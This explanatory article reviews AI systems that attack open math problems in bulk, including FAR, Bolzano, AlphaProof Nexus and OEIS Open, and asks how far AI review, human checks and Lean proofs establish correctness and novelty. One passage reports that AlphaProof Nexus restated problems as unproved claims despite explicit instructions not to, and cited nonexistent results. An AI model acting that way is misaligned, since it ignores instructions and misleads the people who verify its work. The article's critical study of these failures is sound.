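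An independent set in this graph can't contain both paired and single points. The largest independent sets have ten points, either one from each pair or all the single points. There are 59,049 independent sets of paired points, counting the empty set, because each pair can contribute its first point, its second point or neither. Their average size is 6⅔. The single points add only 1,023 more sets, so the overall average is about 6.64 and the ratio of the largest size to the average is about 1.51. With more pairs and equally many single points, every point can have as many lines as desired, but the ratio approaches 1.5 instead of 2. This disproves the second half of Conjecture 4 for r = 4.

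The example contains many triangles, so it doesn't affect Conjectures 1 to 3 or the bound on R(3, k). One paper can contain a conjecture that would transform a field and another that fails on a graph of 30 points. FAR may have settled either kind, or a conjecture from another joint paper by the four mathematicians.

### Ikenmeyer, Pak and Panova on symmetric group characters

The symmetric group on n objects is the set of all ways to rearrange them. Three objects have six rearrangements. One leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two rotate all three. A character assigns a number to each rearrangement, and rearrangements of the same type receive the same number. The irreducible characters are the basic ones, and every other character is a sum of them. Three objects have three irreducible characters, labeled by the ways to write 3 as a sum.

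| Character | Nothing moves | Two objects swap | All three rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Each number in the middle row is one less than the number of objects that stay in place. Other rows have no simple rule when n is large, and mathematicians would like to know whether the numbers count anything.

A character can be negative, so it can't always be a count, but its square might be. The middle row has an easy method. If any objects stay in place, the first is set aside, and the count is the number of ordered pairs of the others that stay in place, allowing repeats. If nothing moves, two objects remain and form four pairs, matching 2² = 4. If two objects swap, none remain, so the count is zero. If every object moves, the count is one by convention.

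Computer scientists make this idea precise with a class of counting problems called #P. A problem belongs to #P if a fast program can check whether any proposed item should be counted. One example is counting the ways to color a map with three colors so that neighboring countries differ, since a program can quickly check any particular coloring.

In *Positivity of the symmetric group characters is as hard as the polynomial time hierarchy* (2022), Ikenmeyer, Pak and Panova studied how hard it is to determine the sign of a character. They also proved that the squares of the characters are not in #P unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, as *Vanishing of Schubert Coefficients* (2024) explains. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly complicated kinds of questions. Those at the first level are about whether a solution exists, and those at the second are about whether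 some choice works against every possible reply, as in a very short game. Most researchers believe that each level contains questions that the level below doesn't, so a collapse would be a great surprise.

Suppose the square of every character counted items that a fast program could check. Then every nonzero character would have at least one such item, which would serve as a proof that the character is not zero. Ikenmeyer and colleagues had shown that deciding whether a character is zero is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary #P counts are equal. So there would also be a short, checkable proof whenever two such counts differ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

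A related problem concerns Kronecker coefficients, which describe how the product of two characters breaks down into irreducible ones. Multiplying the middle row of the table by itself gives 4, 0 and 1, which is the sum of all three rows, so the three Kronecker coefficients are all 1. These coefficients are never negative. In 1938, Murnaghan posed the problem of finding what they count. Pak has conjectured that they are not in #P, which would rule out an answer of the usual kind. In 2024, *Vanishing of Schubert Coefficients* described that conjecture as "wide open".

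Extending the argument about characters to Kronecker coefficients in the most direct way would be difficult. It would require showing that deciding whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero is as hard as the corresponding problem for characters, which would also settle an open question in quantum computing. A question about a particular family of characters might be much easier. FAR's result could concern either topic, or another question the three mathematicians asked.

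### Lund, Saraf and Wolf on lines in finite spaces

A finite field is a number system with finitely many numbers, q, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work as usual. If q is prime, the numbers are the remainders after division by q. A line over this field has q points, a plane has q², and three-dimensional space has q³, so geometric questions can become questions about counting points.

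A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set contains all of some line through that point, except possibly the point itself.

For example, the plane with q = 3 has nine points, and removing (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves a Nikodym set of six points. For the point (1, 1), the line x + y = 2 works because its other points, (0, 2) and (2, 0), are both in the set. For the removed point (0, 0), the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2) works. Each of the other seven points also has such a line.

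In large planes, Nikodym sets must be much bigger than Kakeya sets. With q = 101, the smallest Kakeya set has 5,201 points, about 51% of the plane, while every Nikodym set has at least 9,185, or 90%. As q grows, the smallest Kakeya set's share of the plane approaches one half, while the smallest Nikodym set's share approaches 100%. The main conjecture about Nikodym sets is that they fill nearly the whole space in every dimension.

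In *Finite field Kakeya and Nikodym sets in three dimensions* (2016), Lund, Saraf and Wolf proved that a Nikodym set in three dimensions contains at least 38% of the points in the space when q is large enough. Some Kakeya sets contain only 25%, so the result showed, for the first time for all large fields, that the smallest Nikodym sets in three dimensions are larger than the smallest Kakeya sets.

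The work on Kakeya sets builds on an argument Zeev Dvir found in 2008. If a Kakeya set over a finite field with q elements were very small, some nonzero polynomial of degree less than q would be zero at every point of the set. The set contains a line in every direction. On each of these lines the polynomial would have q zeros, more than its degree, so it would reduce to the zero polynomial there. Its highest-degree part would then be zero in that direction. Since this holds for every direction, the highest-degree part would be zero everywhere, which is impossible.

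Saraf and Sudan later improved the bound by requiring the polynomial to have repeated zeros. Lund and colleagues refined this by choosing the number of repetitions at each point at random, so that the average need not be a whole number. In three dimensions, this raised the lower bound on the size of Kakeya sets from 20.8% to 21.1% of the space.

Conjecture 1.4 was proposed to make further progress on Nikodym sets. It concerns a collection of at least a fixed fraction of q³ lines, where the number of them in any one plane stays below some limit that grows faster than q. The conjecture is that these lines together cover nearly all the points in the space.

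The condition on planes is necessary because half of the planes in a parallel family together contain about q³/2 lines, but these lines cover only half the space. According to the conjecture, lines can cover so few points only if many of them lie in the same planes.

Conjecture 1.4 implies the main conjecture on Nikodym sets in three dimensions. Suppose a Nikodym set were missing 10% of the points. Each missing point has a line through it whose other points are all in the set, so these lines are all different. The lines for half of the missing points form a collection of q³/20 lines that avoids the other half, so it leaves at least 5% of the space uncovered. Lund and colleagues showed that no plane can contain more than about q^(3/2) such lines, so the collection satisfies the condition in Conjecture 1.4. If the conjecture is true, the lines must cover nearly all of the space, which contradicts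 the 5% left uncovered.

Arrangements in which each point has its own line that avoids all the other points also appear outside finite fields. *Large point-line matchings and small Nikodym sets* (2026) uses such arrangements on whole-number grids to construct points and lines in ordinary space, with each line a certain distance from every point except its own.

Lund and colleagues also stated a much stronger version, Conjecture 1.5, in which only slightly more than q^(5/2) lines are needed, with at most q^(3/2)/2 in any plane, and the lines miss at most a constant times q^(5/2) points. They had less evidence for this version and introduced it as a statement to which they knew of no counterexample. When q is a perfect square, they had examples showing that neither the required number of lines nor the number of missed points could be lowered by much.

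A proof of Conjecture 1.4 would settle the main problem on Nikodym sets in three dimensions, while a counterexample to Conjecture 1.5 could have no effect on that problem. The mathematicians who posed Conjecture 1.4 considered even the case of prime q very interesting. Tao's *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* still listed both the main conjecture and Conjecture 1.4 as unproved in November 2025, nine months before the FAR paper.

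## How do we know the results are correct and new?

FAR's developers read 15 of the 77 recommended results themselves, choosing ones they found especially interesting. According to Adrien, all 15 were correct. Someone else had obtained one of them a few months earlier, but FAR's automated searches had missed it.

Adrien mentions no human check of the other 62. The evidence for them is that FAR's AI reviewers accepted them and its triage selected them. They may all be correct and new, but the author review can't establish that.

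### The 15 results that the authors checked

If a share p of a large pool of results is wrong, the chance that 15 results drawn at random are all correct is (1 − p)¹⁵. For p = 18%, this is about 5%. So if all 15 are correct, we can say with 95% confidence that less than about 18% of the pool is wrong. For a pool of only 77, similar reasoning gives a slightly tighter limit of 12 wrong results, or 16%.

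These limits don't apply to FAR's 77 results, because the authors picked the 15 for interest rather than at random. This could make errors more or less common among the 15 than among the rest. Surprising claims attract attention and are also more likely to be wrong, but the authors may have preferred short, clear arguments in areas they know well, where mistakes are probably rarer. In an extreme hypothetical case, if 20 of the other 62 results were wrong and all 20 were long calculations that the authors found dull, the check would still have come out at 15 out of 15.

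Checking a random sample of the remaining 62 results would be more informative. If specialists checked 15 and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 62 were wrong. If they checked 30 and found none, that limit would fall to four.

How closely people read the results also matters. Zámečník and colleagues sent four of their system's results to researchers whose papers had posed the questions. These researchers confirmed all four, but had reviewed only the main idea of two. Adrien doesn't say whether FAR's authors checked every line. They were also judging their own system, so a check by outside specialists would carry more weight.

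### How many errors could AI review let through?

FAR's AI reviewers accepted 598 of 1,050 answers. Those 598 could include few errors or many, depending on how strict the reviewers were. The figures in the following table are hypothetical. They show how many of the 1,050 answers would have to be correct, and how many wrong, to produce 598 acceptances if the reviewers accept 95% of correct answers.

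| Share of wrong answers that reviewers accept | Correct answers among the 1,050 | Wrong answers among the 1,050 | Wrong answers among the 598 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 606 | 444 | 22 |
| 15% | 551 | 499 | 75 |
| 30% | 435 | 615 | 184 |

All three rows fit the pilot's counts equally well. In the last one, almost a third of the accepted resolutions are wrong.

The author review is weak evidence about which row is closest. If triage took no account of correctness, the 77 results would include about ten wrong ones at the 15% rate and about 24 at the 30% rate. Fifteen random picks would all be correct about one time in ten with ten wrong results, and less than one time in 500 with 24. A perfect score would be strong evidence against the 30% rate if the picks had been random, but triage or the authors' own selection may have favored correct results.

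Approval by reviewers can also mean less when the problems are harder, because fewer of the answers are correct. Suppose the same reviewers, who accept 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, receive 1,000 answers to much harder questions, and only 100 are correct. They accept 95 correct answers and 135 wrong ones, so most of what they approve is wrong. Such a low share of correct answers is realistic. *First Proof*, a project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research, had two or three mathematicians referee each proof in its second round. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, three of them correct, after leaving out one system that made many errors.

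More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each accept 15% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, about 2% of wrong answers get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, the share remains 15%. Two copies of one model may make many of the same mistakes, and they can also mislead each other. In the system by Zámečník and colleagues, agents build on notes from earlier rounds. The researchers warn that if the reviewing model accepts a false intermediate claim, later agents may repeat it with growing confidence.

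### How well do models check proofs?

Experiments on AI proof checking give mixed results. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to FAR's task. It used lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem, from papers posted in the last week of August 2025. Models wrote proofs of these lemmas, and a separate call to the same model judged each proof. Human experts then read 44 of the proofs and agreed with 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptances, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 83% of GPT-5's.

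If FAR's reviewers were equally reliable, between 100 and 200 of the 598 accepted resolutions would be wrong. This comparison is rough because the experts read only 10 to 20 proofs per model, and all three models are older than the ones listed in the FAR paper.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on 11 valid and 10 invalid research-level proofs. When the model read each proof in the ordinary way, it missed the flawed statements in the invalid ones. It could not rigorously check the outside theorems a proof cited, so it could accept text that looked formal but had no mathematical content. It also raised pedantic objections to valid proofs.

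The same paper presents an agent that checks proofs strictly, step by step. It found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. One of the three it rejected divided by numbers that could be zero under the stated condition. The human expert had assumed they were positive, as specialists in that area usually do. Ten out of ten is a good result, but by the same calculation as for FAR's 15, it is compatible with a checker that misses up to 26% of invalid proofs.

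*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used three models to grade 435 AI-written proofs of contest problems, for a total of $2.74. Human experts had passed 94 of the proofs, or 22%. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed slightly fewer than the experts did, by 3 to 7 percentage points depending on which model had written the proof. This suggests that AI review need not be lenient overall, even when it is cheap. But a judge can pass about the right number of proofs and still pass the wrong ones. If it rejected 30 of the 94 good proofs and accepted 20 bad ones, its total of 84 would still be close to the experts' total.

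In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people grade individual proofs. They planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. Two human experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

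Contest problems are easier to grade than open ones because they have known solutions. Someone who reviews a proof of an open conjecture has no known solution to compare it with and may not even know whether the conjecture is true. FAR's reviewers had this harder task, so a false acceptance rate of 15% is plausible, and 30% is possible.

### The Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong after AI review. The team ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the Erdős website listed as open in early December 2025. Shengtong Zhang, one of FAR's five authors, contributed to the paper's mathematics.

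Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its own AI verifier passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27. Experts in those areas then examined the 27 carefully and consulted outside specialists when they weren't sure whether a result was new. The 212 responses ended up as follows.

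| Verdict | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but a solution already existed | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 responses that people could grade, 68.5% were flawed even though the AI verifier had passed them. FAR's reviewers may have done much better, since they used newer models and the questions in ordinary papers are probably easier than open Erdős problems. Still, these figures show that when most answers are wrong, another model's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

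In most of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers, Aletheia had confused two valid meanings of a technical term because nobody had told it which conventions the website used. In others, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem, which made it too easy.

Problem 75 shows how hard this can be to notice. It asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colors if any two points joined by a line must have different colors. ℵ₁ is the smallest infinite number greater than the number of whole numbers. The graph must also meet a second condition: among any n of its points, at least the same fixed share must have no lines between them.

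Aletheia's graph has a point for every pair (x, y) in which x comes before y in a very long ordered list. Each point (x, y) has lines to the points (y, z). To find a large independent set among any n of these pairs, we toss a coin for each entry to label it "left" or "right". We keep a pair if its first entry is "left" and its second is "right". Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least n/4 pairs. No line connects two kept pairs, because the entry they share would need both labels.

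This part of the argument is correct, but the graph is too big, because the intended question also requires it to have only ℵ₁ points. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which omitted this condition. The answer was also essentially in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which Aletheia hadn't cited. Another part of the proof contained an invalid step, which the researchers repaired by adding an assumption.

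FAR could run into the same problem. A reviewer that compares an extracted problem with its source paper can catch a copying error, but not a condition that the paper's author forgot to write down. Someone who knows the subject has to ask whether a mathematician would have found the question, as stated, difficult.

### Has someone already found the answer?

Feng and colleagues spent the most time checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problems, though they had expected verification to be the hard part. At one point they counted nine new autonomous solutions, but they reduced this to five after further searches and advice from outside experts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) gives the number as four.

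In five of the eight cases with known solutions, Aletheia itself found that someone had already published the answer. In the other three, it produced a solution, and people later discovered an earlier one. One of these three problems, number 397, was a variant of a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Another, number 1089, had been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős.

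A search for the problem's name or wording would probably miss a remark like that. Even on a well-known list, "open" can mean only that someone searched online and found no solution. In the fall of 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to look for published solutions to Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that they found solutions to ten that the website had not marked as solved. Open questions in recent papers may also have been answered already. Jenne and colleagues cite a review of 20 questions that another project had taken from recent papers and already filtered. For 30% of the questions, the answer was potentially in earlier work that those papers cited.

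Finding one known result among FAR's 15 is therefore unsurprising, but 15 results are too few to estimate the share of known results precisely. If the 15 had been a random sample from a large pool of results, up to 28% of the pool could be already known, at the same 95% confidence.

Problems that someone has already solved are also likely to make up a larger share of those FAR resolves than of those it attempts, because they are often easier than problems nobody has managed to solve. For example, suppose 10% of the attempted problems already have published answers, and FAR correctly resolves these twice as often as the others. Then about 18% of its correct resolutions would repeat known results.

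Feng and colleagues suggest that many of the problems they resolved had stayed listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They find it highly plausible that people had already found even the apparently new solutions but never published them because they seemed too minor. Their experts judged that none of these five solutions was enough for a research paper on its own, although a generalization of the solution to problem 1051 led to one.

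Known results also raise a question of credit, because a language model's training text may include the proof it later produces. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They read the records of Aletheia's reasoning for the three solutions that turned out to repeat earlier ones, and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions directly. But such records can't show what a model learned in training. The earlier result that FAR repeated was only a few months old, so it may have been too recent for the training data. If so, FAR probably found it independently.

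The 13 successes are 1.9% of the 700 problems, but Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that this is not a success rate for proving open problems. The 13 include solutions found in the literature as well as new ones, and the 700 depend on the website's labels, which were sometimes wrong. Only five of the solutions, or 0.7% of the 700, appear to be new. Three of those settle just one part of a problem with several parts, so Aletheia newly solved two problems in full, or 0.3%. Even that figure isn't exact, because nobody checked most of the 488 responses that the AI verifier didn't pass.

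### What would a Lean proof add?

Adrien describes checks by AI agents and by FAR's authors, but none in Lean. A Lean proof of each result would remove most of the doubt about whether the reasoning is valid, since a confident tone or an impressive-looking citation can't affect Lean's check. Readers would no longer have to estimate how many wrong proofs the AI reviewers missed.

Such proofs take especially much work to write if they depend on theorems that nobody has put into Lean. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues noted that Lean covered only a tiny part of the research literature. Its coverage has begun to grow. In October and November, Axiom's *Notes from the frontier* announced Lean versions of several major works, including the classification of finite simple groups and the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. But combinatorics papers often rely on specialized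 results that may still be missing from Lean.

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. In the invented conjecture about sparse networks, leaving out the requirement that the graph be in one piece allowed a four-point counterexample. If a Lean version omitted the same requirement, Lean would accept that disproof even though the original conjecture is true.

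Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The claim that n − 1 is less than n for every n is therefore false in Lean, because it fails when n is zero. A mathematician who writes the same claim on paper would mean ordinary subtraction, which makes it true.

A system that attempts many formal statements is likely to resolve a disproportionate number of the faulty ones, since a missing condition often makes a statement easy to disprove. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of formal conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, acknowledges that some of its statements are probably faulty. But it also reports that a human reviewed all 44 conjectures from the encyclopedia that an earlier system had resolved, and found no mistranslations.

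Testing definitions on easier questions can catch faulty statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), another collection of problems in Lean, includes special cases and variants of some open conjectures. If a program disproves a case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong. In the example about sparse networks, the four-point graph would show at once that something was missing.

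Checking formal statements by hand takes time, even when the proofs are finished. In early October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

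Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro found the same simple counterexample to Erdős problem 397 as Aletheia had, and another AI system, Harmonic's Aristotle, formalized the result in Lean. The proof was valid, but a person found the 2012 Chinese test, which showed that the problem had been solved more than a decade earlier.

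## How does FAR compare with other systems that attempt open problems in bulk?

Other projects have run AI on hundreds or thousands of open problems. Bolzano, built by Zámečník and colleagues, is the closest to FAR because it also extracts problems from research papers and writes its proofs in ordinary prose. AutoMath, a program by Jeremy Kalfus, searches for its own problems. AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS Open (OEIS is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences) and FrontierMath Erdős all work from conjectures written in Lean. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems and published the results in October 2026. Left to Solve is a website that offers open problems to anyone with an AI agent.

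| System | Source of problems | Who selects them | How answers are checked | Tried and settled | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | Combinatorics papers | AI agents | AI review; its authors read 15 | 4,717 tried, 77 recommended | No figure |
| Bolzano | Papers in combinatorics and computer science | AI agents, within collections that people chose | AI review, some human review | About 3,800 tried, about 200 settled | No figure |
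| AutoMath | Its own search | AI agents | AI review, Lean optional | One result, number tried unknown | No figure |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős problems and OEIS | Contributors to a Lean collection; Gemini | Lean | 353 tried, 9 settled; 492 tried, 44 settled | A few hundred dollars (Erdős) |
| OEIS Open | The same 492 OEIS conjectures | Gemini | Lean | 492 tried, 147 settled; 100 tried, 44 settled | Up to $50; up to $200 |
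| FrontierMath Erdős | Erdős problems | Thomas Bloom | Lean | 68 tried, 2 settled | Up to $300 |
| OpenAI's October release | Open problems across mathematics | OpenAI | Lean for 42% of results | About 4,000 tried, 372 results | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
| Left to Solve | Public lists and papers | Users | Lean | 2,616 reported solutions, number tried unknown | Users pay for their own agents |

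### Problems taken from papers

Bolzano works on a problem in rounds. A prover, a language model instructed to look for proofs, counterexamples and special cases, writes a response. A verifier, also a language model, looks for gaps and decides what to keep in three shared documents: notes on ideas and failed approaches, detailed candidate proofs, and an account of the current outcome. A summarizer writes a short record of the round. The next prover starts from these documents, so it can finish an argument that an earlier one left incomplete. The system can run several provers in parallel, but the bulk experiments used only one, at the model's highest reasoning setting.

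None of these agents could search the web or run code, because the developers wanted to test pure reasoning about the supplied text. The agents that extracted the problems did have web search.

Specialists chose the problems for Bolzano's first eight results and, in some cases, also gave strategic guidance. Zámečník and colleagues class six of the eight as publishable research. They then ran the system without such guidance on four collections of papers. Three of these involve either a long-running combinatorics workshop or STOC, FOCS and SODA, leading conferences in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 worked for four rounds on each problem in the first two collections below, and GPT-5.6 Sol worked for two rounds on each problem in the other two.

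| Collection | Problems | Promising outputs | Share promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 16% | 90 |
| Papers from STOC 2026 | 420 | 41 | 10% | 4 |
| Papers from earlier years of the three conferences | 900 | 57 | 6% | 40 |
| Papers linked to the Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | 880 | 137 | 16% | 80 |

The last column's total of 214 combines confirmed results with estimates. For STOC 2026, the developers counted only the four results that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed. The other three figures are estimates that rely partly on language models' judgments, although the developers say that feedback from authors suggests they are reasonable. In those three collections, 47% of the promising outputs count as solved. At that rate, the 41 promising outputs from STOC would include about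 19 solved problems instead of four.

One of the four confirmed results concerns a question in the source paper about how to prove that a polynomial is zero or negative somewhere. The obvious proof is to name a point where this happens, and a computer can easily check the point if its coordinates are fractions. Bolzano constructed a bowl-shaped polynomial of degree four in two variables, with fractions as coefficients, that touches zero at a single point. That point has an irrational coordinate, so it can't be written as a pair of fractions. In one variable, (x² − 2)² also reaches zero only at irrational points, but it has two of them with a hump in between, so it isn't bowl-shaped.

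Another result compares two ways of using a matrix to compute whether at least one of m pairs of switches has both switches on. One method, a monotone span program, can do it with 2m rows. Bolzano proved that the other, a certain type of monotone rank program, needs m × 2ᵐ rows. For 20 pairs, that is 40 rows compared with almost 21 million. The other two results concern using very little memory to find a hidden dense block in a network, and the depth of quantum circuits that join or split certain states.

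The 1,600 problems from new papers allow the closest comparison with FAR, because they came from similar papers and the FAR paper also lists GPT-5.5 among its models. Bolzano's developers selected 16% of those outputs for human assessment, and 13% across all four collections. FAR's AI reviewers accepted answers to almost the same share, 13% of the problems it attempted. FAR's triage then reduced this to 1.6%, so people received about 16 outputs to assess for every 1,000 problems attempted, compared with about 128 from Bolzano.

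AutoMath goes further than Bolzano in that nobody has to supply a collection of papers. It keeps a queue of candidate problems, a registry of those it has tried and a folder of work on each. It passes apparent successes to separate verification and audit stages. *An automated proof that R(B_8, B_10) = 37* (Kalfus and Lidický, 2026) describes a result from a run of about 30 minutes, including the time spent finding the problem.

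A book graph is a set of triangles that share one line, like pages along a spine, and B₈ has eight triangles. R(B₈, B₁₀) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains a B₈ or has a B₁₀ among its missing lines. Mathematicians already knew this number was 37 or 38.

To rule out 38, the proof assumes that some graph with 37 points has neither book. In such a graph, any two joined points have at most seven common neighbors, and for any two unjoined points, at most nine others are joined to neither. This limits the number of triples in which all three points are joined or none are. A formula from 1959 gives the exact number of such triples from the points' degrees, and that number is always at least the limit. The two must therefore be equal, which happens only if every point has degree 18 and both are 1,776. Any two joined points must then have exactly seven common neighbors,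 and any two unjoined points exactly ten.

The last step represents the graph as a 37-by-37 table, with a 1 where two points are joined and a 0 elsewhere. The table has 37 characteristic numbers, called eigenvalues, which must add up to zero because no point is joined to itself. But the exact pattern of common neighbors forces one eigenvalue to be 18 and the others to add up to −54. The total would be −36 instead of zero, so no such graph exists.

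AutoMath failed to write this proof in Lean during the run. Kalfus and Lidický later produced a Lean version using GPT-5.5 Pro and a colleague's help. In earlier attempts, AI systems often proved only that no graph with the final pattern exists, and assumed that a counterexample would need to have that pattern. The paper doesn't report how many other problems AutoMath has tried, so its success rate can't be compared with FAR's.

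### Problems already written in Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus receives a Lean file with a statement and a gap where the proof should be. A language model writes part of the proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. AlphaProof, an older system built for competition problems in Lean, tries to fill the remaining gaps. AlphaProof Nexus also stores partial proofs, which cheaper models compare and give ratings similar to those of chess players. It works more on the proofs with high ratings.

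Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe how their system failed. It often reduced a problem to a single unproved claim that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when explicitly told not to. In other cases it relied on results from the literature that did not exist. Neither error can produce a finished Lean proof, because Lean requires every step. In a prose proof from FAR or Bolzano, a reviewer has to notice the missing argument.

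AlphaProof Nexus's nine successes among Erdős's problems come from 353 Lean statements, some of which are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of them. It settled two of the three parts of one problem and only a variant of another, so both remain open. The status of the seventh depends on which definition of density Erdős meant.

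For the OEIS experiment, Gemini was instructed to choose conjectures that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. It chose 500 out of 2,649, of which eight were excluded for technical reasons. To guard against faulty translations, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 of the remaining 492 conjectures.

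*OEIS Open* reports a much higher yield on the same 492 conjectures from general-purpose models with a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Newer models probably account for part of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model in AlphaProof Nexus. But Tsoukalas and colleagues found that a basic agent, without AlphaProof or the ratings, could solve all nine of the Erdős problems, though it cost more on the harder ones. This suggests that elaborate search methods matter less as models improve. Zámečník and colleagues didn't compare Bolzano with direct use of the same models, so it is unclear how much its rounds contribute.

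Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result in *OEIS Open*, resolving 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures called Lite, with a limit of $200 per conjecture. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference. There may have been little to find, because the papers went up only to 2022 and the OEIS entries for 47% of the full set of conjectures list no links or references. Access to papers could matter more for FAR's problems, which come from research articles that build on earlier ones.

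Bloom chose much harder problems for FrontierMath Erdős. One criterion was that a human's answer to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In the main test, with one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved problems 74 and 126.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. The problem is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set's largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The disproof cost $405, so it doesn't count toward the main score of two out of 68.

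Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Including these, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68. It succeeded in all six of its attempts at problem 74, but in only one of three at problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and FAR might have resolved some of its remaining problems by trying them again with the same model.

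### OpenAI's release and Left to Solve

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, each on an open problem or a set of closely related ones. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's method was simpler than Bolzano's rounds. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

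OpenAI reported results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9%, but not all of them are full solutions. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, before subtracting the three withdrawn proofs. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to the model and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

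Left to Solve is a website whose users supply the AI models. An engineering student in France built the site, which takes problems from the Erdős list, the OEIS, Wikipedia, research papers and other sources. A user's agent picks a problem, works on it on the user's own computer and sends back a Lean proof, which a program checks. On 26 November, the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a Lean statement. It had received 368 valid proofs, mostly of known results, and listed no open problem as solved.

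Five days later, IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026) put the number of reported solutions at 2,616. If all of these were for open problems, at least 677 of those problems had no Lean statement on the site on 26 November. A person or program would have had to write those statements within days, leaving little time to check that they match the original questions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, argues that thousands of the accepted proofs need further assessment and that many address the wrong question.

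### Why the percentages can't be ranked

GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the OEIS conjectures with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with up to $300 per problem. Both tests required Lean proofs, so most of this difference must come from the problems. Many differences between systems probably have the same cause. We can therefore infer almost nothing from FAR's rate of 1.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 30% about which would do better on the same list.

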